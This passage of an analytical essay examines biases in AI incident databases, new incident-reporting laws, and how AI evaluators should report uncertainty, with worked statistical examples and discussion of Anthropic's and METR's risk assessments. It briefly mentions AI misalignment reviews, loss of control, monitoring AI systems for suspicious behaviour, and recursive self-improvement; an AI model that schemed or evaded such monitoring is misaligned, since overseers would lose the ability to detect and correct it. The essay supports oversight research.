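A search for old cases causes a different error. Suppose an earlier quarter had 90 entries at the usual stage and later reached 150, and then an editor's special project raised its total to 180. That quarter now looks only 50% complete at that stage, instead of 60%. If the latest quarter also has 90 entries at that stage, an analyst who applies the new percentage will estimate a total of 180 instead of 150, which assumes that someone will do a similar search for the latest quarter.

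*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* corrected its AIID counts for the delay between an incident and each news report about it. This leaves out the time editors take afterwards, which can be months, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out. For deepfakes, the median delay to a news report since 2021 was one day, so the correction would treat recent months as nearly complete even if editors had a long backlog. The paper itself recommends that future models let delays vary over time, to allow for editorial changes and new regulation.

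Definitions have changed more than once. By 2022, the AIID had a backlog of submissions that did not meet its criteria, according to McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. The database now separates incidents from "issues", which are harms that have not yet occurred or come to light, and from "variants", which repeat a known incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. The October 2026 handbook clarifies that editors may create one entry for a disinformation campaign and others for notable events within it, and how often they do so will affect the count.

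### New reporting duties in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* notes. Mengesha and colleagues call its scope very narrow. It applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Companies must report such events to the state but need not disclose them publicly. New York's RAISE Act will impose similarly narrow duties from 2027.

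SB 53 should therefore have little direct effect on the AIID or the OECD monitor. The greater risk is treating California's own reports as a trend. They start from zero in January 2026, so any increase in the first years could come from companies learning what to report. From 2027, adding these reports to New York's could count the same event twice.

The EU AI Act has two separate requirements to report serious incidents. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must report to the EU's AI Office. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models began in 2025. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must report to national authorities. *Scheming in the wild* gives deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents.

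The second duty would apply to far more organisations, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delays them until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Organisations will presumably file few reports under Article 73 before those dates, because few if any systems will count as high-risk under the Act until then.

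When they begin, the break in the series could be large. If companies now make one harm in twenty public and the law leads them to report one in two, reports will increase tenfold with no change in harm. Two start dates could produce two jumps. The Act's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, so the official series would miss events that the AIID includes.

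The effect on public databases is harder to predict. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the EU's reports. Journalists may learn of some events from official investigations, perhaps months later, which would add late entries to earlier years. Companies might also make fewer voluntary disclosures once they have reported an event privately.

### Which remedies would help

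The easiest remedy is to publish two dates for every entry, one for the harm and one for when editors added it. Analysts could then reconstruct any vintage, measure the full delay and notice when editors speed up. The AIID's handbook already distinguishes the two dates, but a note explaining the gap between them is optional. Recording how editors found each incident would also let analysts set aside those found through special projects like the one on Kosovo. Neither record would cover harms that never reached the database.

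Capture-recapture tries to estimate the missing harms from the overlap between two lists. If list A has 400 incidents, list B has 300, and 120 are on both, then B seems to catch 30% of incidents. Its own 300 would then imply 1,000 in total:

total = A × B / overlap = 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000.

This works only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 incidents were widely publicised. List A includes 70% of the publicised incidents and 10% of the rest, and list B includes 50% and 10%. The lists still have 400 and 300 entries, but now they share 180, so the estimate is 667. The usual 95% interval, about 620 to 710, excludes the true total of 1,000.

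The real lists probably depend on each other in this way. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* combines the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third repository, AIAAIC, and notes that all three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. They also differ in scope. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found 905 entries in AIAAIC and 657 in the AIID on the same day in May 2024, but AIAAIC also accepts controversies about AI. An analyst would first have to restrict both lists to the same kind of event and match the entries by hand, because every missed match inflates the estimate. If the matching is careful, the estimate is best read as a lower bound on the number of incidents.

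Dividing a count of incidents by a measure of use gives a rate. California's records show 23.4 million autonomous miles between December 2020 and November 2024, and the AIID had 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents in that period, or 1.67 per million miles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports that the rate declined while the raw count stayed flat, which it attributes to growth in driving. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with a constant rate.

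Few other AI systems have a measure of use as good as miles driven. For deepfakes, the same paper used the number of "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight software projects, which is a weak guide to how many deepfakes people make. Suppose use appears to have doubled in 2025, but each year's figure could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Use might then have fallen by 11% or grown to 4.5 times its 2024 level. Even if people noticed and reported incidents at the same rate as before, the 55% rise in entries would be compatible with anything from a 65% fall in harm per use to a 75% rise.

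Editors could keep the search constant by checking a fixed panel of newspapers, courts and regulators every month, applying the same written criteria, and publishing the resulting incident count separately from the full database. If they suddenly took an interest in one country's press, the trend in the panel count would not be affected. The count would still reflect changes in what journalists choose to cover, and the panel would gradually become outdated as outlets closed and harms moved elsewhere. When editors replaced the panel, running the old and new ones side by side for a year would show how much of a change in the count came from the switch. Counting under both old and new definitions for a period would help in the same way whenever a database changes its definitions.

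Two dates and a fixed panel are worth adopting first, because the databases could introduce both without anyone else's cooperation and they would remove much of the error that editors introduce. Telling whether harm has increased or people are noticing more of it requires records like California's, which combine compulsory reports with a reliable measure of use.

### Is a rough count better than none?

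Defenders of these databases can reasonably argue that governments cannot wait for perfect data, and that ignoring the counts would mean relying on anecdotes. Mengesha and colleagues add that a constant bias matters less for a trend than for a level. Whether a rough count is useful then depends on how large the change in the count is compared with plausible changes in reporting.

If the chance of a harm being noticed, reported and accepted into the database could have doubled or halved in a year, we can't tell from a 55% rise in entries whether the number of harms went up. A much larger rise can be enough to tell. The AIID recorded about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month in the years before good tools became widely available, and has averaged roughly six or seven a month since March 2022. Changes in reporting could explain this on their own only if each incident had become about thirty times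 as likely to be recorded. Journalists certainly became more interested in deepfakes, but an increase that large is implausible, so the number of harmful deepfakes very probably rose, though nobody can say by how much.

A rough count is also enough to show that a kind of harm exists, and a single well-documented case can justify an investigation. Atherton and McGregor consider the AIID strongest as a map of documented events and weakest as a complete census. The objection fails when people use the count to rank companies or countries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A ranking would partly favour little-known firms, and could leave a regulator worse informed than having no ranking.

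## How AI evaluators should report uncertainty

AI evaluators should estimate the total error of a published result, or at least tell readers which errors the reported interval leaves out. Readers take an interval as the range that probably contains the true value, but most published intervals cover only sampling error. When capabilities are changing fast, the omitted errors can be larger than the sampling error, so readers are more confident than the evidence allows.

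The last step is to combine the errors. If they are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if sampling error is typically 3 points and the error from progress since the test is typically 12, the total is √(3² + 12²), or 12.4 points. Running nine times as many tests would cut the sampling error to 1 point, but would reduce the total only to 12.0.

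Leaving progress since the measurement out of a published interval matters most when the interval is narrow. METR's time-horizon intervals also cover the choice of tasks, and they are so wide that three months of progress at the recent pace would often fit inside them. On the freelance benchmark, the best score may rise in a single month by as much as the sampling margin of error.

The claim about readers is harder to establish, because many never see an interval. The economist Charles Manski has spent years documenting what he calls "incredible certitude". In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (2019), he finds that analysts routinely predict a policy's effects exactly and rarely express uncertainty, although the predictions often depend on unsupported assumptions and limited data. Jessica Hullman made the same point to the US President's council of science advisers in *Advice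 for the government on communicating uncertainty* (2022), using Manski's term "conventional certitude" for the habit of presenting point estimates as the truth because everybody expects it.

### How readers react to an interval

Officials and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will confuse people and undermine trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants saw only a number, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower.

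People noticed the uncertainty, which is some evidence that readers don't ignore intervals. Their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, people should be less confident in an uncertain number. Van der Bles also warned, in remarks published by the Nuffield Foundation, that people may feel misled if uncertain estimates are presented as absolutes.

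Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, 2021) repeated the test during the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but did not affect trust in its source. A vague statement that uncertainty existed could lower trust in both, although the effect varied between countries.

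That finding is a problem for evaluators who want to list the errors they left out, because wording like "Other sources of error may apply" lowers trust and gives the reader nothing to use. A specific statement is better, such as "If the tasks are mislabelled as often as in our last audit, the score is 4 points too high." Both studies measured trust, though, and neither shows that people make better decisions when they see a range.

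### Errors that nobody can measure

A stronger objection is that some errors have no known size, so any number an evaluator gives them is invented. Manski's own warning applies here, since a wide interval can depend on assumptions as poorly supported as those behind a narrow one.

Manski recommends bounds, which show how much of a finding comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. Suppose an evaluator runs an AI agent on 200 tasks, and the testing software crashes on 30 of them. The agent succeeds on 102 of the other 170. Evaluators would usually report 60%, which assumes the agent would have succeeded at the same rate on the crashed tasks. Without that assumption, the success rate is between 102/200 and 132/200, or 51% to 66%. An evaluator can report both the bounds and the 60%, so readers can judge the assumption for themselves.

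Bounds are less helpful when nothing limits the error in one direction. For example, no test of public models sets an upper bound on what a company's unreleased model can do. The evaluator can then give only a lower bound, or a range clearly labelled as a judgement, like METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic.

Whether an honest interval is too wide to use depends on the decision. If a company's policy requires stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 4 hours, an estimate of 8 to 60 hours is precise enough, because the whole interval is above the limit. If the policy sets the limit at 20 hours, the same interval leaves the decision open, and a narrower interval that covered only sampling error would have hidden that.

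### What the statistical guidance covers

Until recently, many developers published benchmark scores without confidence intervals. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied standard survey statistics to the problem, treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Miller recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text. On some popular benchmarks, clustered standard errors are more than three times as large as those that treat each question as independent.

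Miller also advises comparing two models question by question. Suppose each model answers about 60% of 500 questions correctly. If their results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±6.1 points. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, because they tend to miss the same questions, the interval would shrink to about ±4.3 points.

These methods depend on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed that using the bell curve with fewer than a few hundred questions usually makes intervals much too narrow. The table compares this approximation with the Wilson interval, an older alternative that still gives reasonable results in small samples.

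| Tasks solved | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77–103% | 70–97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% |

The first row includes impossible values, and the second implies complete certainty after 20 tasks. These problems matter more every year because the long tasks needed to test the best models are expensive, so benchmarks that use them tend to be small. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian methods and provide a simple software package for them.

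Adding questions to an evaluation does not always make it much more precise. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) is about planning an evaluation's precision, which depends on the number of sources as well as the number of problems. If 300 coding problems come from 12 software projects, 25 from each, and results on two problems from the same project have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 problems give about as much precision as 88 independent ones. Doubling the number of problems per project raises this only to 102, while doubling the number of projects raises it to 176.

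*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the most complete official guidance. It recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. In a simple model, the log-odds that an AI system answers a question correctly equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. Fitting such a model also shows how much of the variation comes from the questions and how much from chance between attempts.

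ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* explains that NIST separates two quantities often confused in published scores. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a system always answers the same 50 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is 50% with no uncertainty, because repeating the test always gives the same score. The estimate of its generalized accuracy has an interval of about ±10 points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder.

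The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, takes a similar approach. In 2025 it released HiBayES, a software package that fits multi-level Bayesian models to test results and is meant especially for evaluations with very few data points. A second NIST document covers how to run automated tests, and was still a draft when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on the reliability of AI agents. An average score can hide differences in reliability, because an agent that always completes the same half of its tasks gets the same score as one that completes every task half of the time.

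An evaluator who follows all this advice will have a sound figure for how a given system performed on a given kind of task on the day of the test. To make a claim about what AI can do *now*, the evaluator also needs an estimate of what has changed since the test and a record of how accurate earlier estimates of that kind were. Economists and epidemiologists have more experience with both than AI evaluators do.

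### An invented result, rewritten

Suppose an evaluator announces on 4 May that "AI agents can now do 62% of software maintenance work (95% interval 59–65%)". The evaluator tested one agent between 1 and 5 March, giving it five attempts at each of 200 tasks from 20 companies, and calculated the interval as if the 1,000 attempts were independent. A better report of the same work would look like this.

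| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| System tested | Agent A, version of 1 March, with our own scaffold and up to $20 of computing per attempt |
| Measured result | 62% of attempts succeeded on 1–5 March |
| Error from chance between attempts | ±2 points, for these 200 tasks |
| Error including the choice of tasks | ±10 points, for similar tasks at similar companies |
| Elicitation | Another scaffold did 4 points better on a subset, so Agent A can probably do more than this result suggests |
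| Best released agent on 4 May | 74%, with a 95% interval of 58–85% |
| Other assumptions about progress since March | None: 62%. Twice the usual pace: 83% |
| Left out | Unreleased agents, and work that a program cannot grade |
| Track record | 6 of our 8 earlier intervals for the best released agent contained the value later measured |
| Next test | By 1 August, or sooner if a new agent beats Agent A by 15 points on our 40-task screening test |

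The ±2 is small because Agent A succeeds nearly every time on some tasks and fails nearly every time on others, so repeating the test gives almost the same total. The ±10 is larger because tasks from the same company resemble one another, so the 200 tasks in this example give about as much information as 70 independent ones.

To estimate the figure for 4 May, the evaluator looked at how much the best released agent had improved in earlier 60-day periods. The average gain was 0.54 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Adding 0.54 to the log-odds of 62% gives 74%. The interval combines the variation in past gains with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks (standard error 0.21 in log-odds). The variation in gains accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, and the original announcement left it out.

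The announcement's range of 59–65% covers little of the new interval and misses the new central estimate by 9 points. The announcement also described one agent as "AI agents" and a set of gradable tasks as "software maintenance work". The first two rows of the report and the row on omissions correct this without any downside.

Reporting each source of error separately, rather than in a single combined interval, lets readers use the figures that apply to them. Someone choosing between Agent A and a rival tested on the same tasks needs the error in the difference, in which much of the ±10 cancels. Someone who wants to know whether agents could do this work at another company needs the full ±10 and perhaps more.

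The row on other assumptions covers the choice of statistical model. Epoch AI, a research group, reported this kind of uncertainty when it tested whether AI progress had accelerated since 2023. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit had separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Epoch AI said it could not give a precise growth rate because several other curves also fitted well. Publishing only the best-fitting curve with its interval would have looked more scientific, but readers would not have learned about the other plausible curves.

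### Reporting a saturated test

When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test is saturated, and the evaluator should publish a lower bound on the model's ability. This bound is uncertain too, so the evaluator should calculate it.

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take a person 16 hours. If a model solves 16 of 20 such tasks, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is about 60%, so the evaluator can report a 50% time horizon of "more than 16 hours". If it solves 14 of 20, its observed success rate is 70%, but the lower bound is just under 50%, so these tasks alone don't quite support that claim at the 95% level.

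Reporting lower bounds also prevents a misleading trend. If three successive models all exceed a test suite's limit, a chart of their scores looks like a plateau. Plotting each score as "more than 16 hours", with an upward arrow, shows readers that the suite can no longer measure progress.

Saturation also affects safety decisions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with less conviction, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated. A saturated test is no longer reassuring, because a model far above the test's limit gets the same score as one just above it.

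### Old estimates and planned re-tests

An evaluator who overwrites last year's estimates destroys the only evidence of how accurate those estimates were. Evaluators should keep every estimate available as first published, with its date, its interval and the reason for any later change.

Some organisations already do parts of this. When METR updated its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, it published the original and updated versions together, with an appendix on the differences. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target dates of the company's former safety goals, so readers can check claims of completion against them. For example, one goal dated 19 February 2026 was to find weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as outside bounty hunters, with a target of 1 January 2027. Anthropic recorded it as complete on 6 October.

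With enough vintages, an evaluator can publish the typical size of past revisions. METR's January 2026 revision moved some models' time horizons by more than half, and knowing this helps a reader judge how far to trust a new figure without any statistical theory. The evaluator can also publish the coverage of its past intervals. In the invented report, a method with true 95% coverage would miss at least twice in eight only about 6% of the time. This suggests that the interval is somewhat too narrow, so the evaluator should widen the next one.

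The evaluator can get the later value this requires for the best released agent on 4 May by testing every strong agent that was on the market that day. This takes little effort compared with the original work, but few evaluators seem to do it systematically. It may become impossible if companies withdraw old models, so an agreement to keep them available to testers would help.

Evaluators should also announce in advance what will make them test again. Otherwise they may re-test only when a result surprises them, which is another form of selection. Under the 15-point rule on 40 screening tasks, a new agent exactly as good as Agent A would trigger a full re-test by chance about 4% of the time, if the two disagree on a quarter of the tasks. If the new agent really is 15 points better, the rule detects it only slightly more than half the time. The re-test fixed for 1 August is meant to catch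 what the screen misses.

### A threshold that allows for expected progress

Safety policies often require a company to act once a capability passes some level. If the company waits for a settled measurement, it will act late, because the measurement reflects past capability and new safeguards take time to build.

Suppose a policy requires new safeguards when AI has doubled the pace of research, and the speed-up factor is growing by 5% a month. Measurements arrive four months late, and the safeguards take three months to put in place. To have them ready on time, the company must start when the measured factor reaches

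2 / 1.05^(4 + 3) = 1.42.

If the company started at a measured value of 2, it would be seven months late. The drawback of the lower trigger is that if growth stalls at 1.5, the company will have built safeguards it did not yet need.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research addresses nowcasting error by letting expectations count. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, to meet the threshold, the company can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. The policy defines a doubling as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

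When Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in August, it privately thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa. METR, which had calculated 1.97 from one indicator, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's wording is better because "less than two" doesn't show how close the estimate was to 2, which matters even if the estimate was more likely too high. If the 1.97 had an interval extending a factor of 1.3 either way, with errors equally likely in both directions, the chance that the true value exceeded 2 would be about 45%.

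How large a chance should trigger action depends on the costs. It is worth acting if the probability of being over the threshold exceeds

cost of acting too early / (cost of acting too early + cost of acting too late).

If acting late is nine times as bad as acting early, a 10% chance that the threshold has already been crossed is enough to justify acting. An evaluator cannot decide for a company or a government how bad each error would be, but can report the probability. A statement that the estimate is "below the threshold" omits it.

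Anthropic's position changed within weeks. On 26 October, it warned potential investors in the documents for its planned share sale that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner notes that the last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

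The decision to count expected progress was sound because the evidence arrives so late. Zinner quotes Anthropic describing much of it as "derived from lagging indicators". But the public has very little information to judge this forecast by. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and Anthropic had redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision on the company's website.

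A forecast that gives no probability, measure, threshold or deadline can never be shown wrong. A checkable forecast might give a 70% chance that scores on a named index will rise at least twice as fast as the baseline over the next six months. If the details would help competitors, Anthropic could give the forecast to an outside assessor, who would later publish whether it came true. After several such forecasts, readers would know how far to trust the next one.

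Triggering a threshold early is useful only if the company acts in the extra time. Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical AI development work and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. In November, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

### Do embedded assessors shorten the delay?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The aim is for outside evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had desks, company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

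METR did an earlier review without such access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review came out on 20 October, 97 days after the 15 July cut-off for the models it covered. For its next review, of the section on automated research, METR had the private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data, but it published that review 16 days after this one.

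METR published its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic on the same day and from the same high-access work, but this assessment described October instead of July. METR had finished the work on 29 October, a week before publication. Access therefore made the evidence about three months more recent where METR could study the company's current data instead of judging a report on older models. The assessment still took eleven weeks, and staff numbers limit how often METR can repeat it.

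Access also replaces some of the delay with secrecy. An embedded team may know the current state of the frontier within days, but the public learns it only after the team has written a report and the company has reviewed the report for redactions. Other researchers can't repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

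An embedded team could reduce the delay by publishing a short dated verdict first, such as "as of 29 October, probably near the threshold", and the full analysis later. It could also deposit its detailed estimates with a third party each month and open them after a year, when they would be of little use to competitors. Outsiders would then have a record of successive estimates for unreleased models, which they currently lack, and could see how often the team's intervals had been correct.

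Outsiders may soon depend more on such teams. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. If Anthropic keeps developing models during the pause, tests of its public models will show no progress while the unreleased ones improve. The usual correction for delay would also fail, because it relies on the rate at which public models have been improving.

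*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI development. The limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Enforcing a speed limit requires measuring the speed, and METR's best attempt so far produced a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If the limit were twice the earlier pace, that range would not show whether it had been exceeded. A workable law would have to specify the index, the baseline period, and whether a company must show that it is probably under the limit or a regulator must show that it is probably over.
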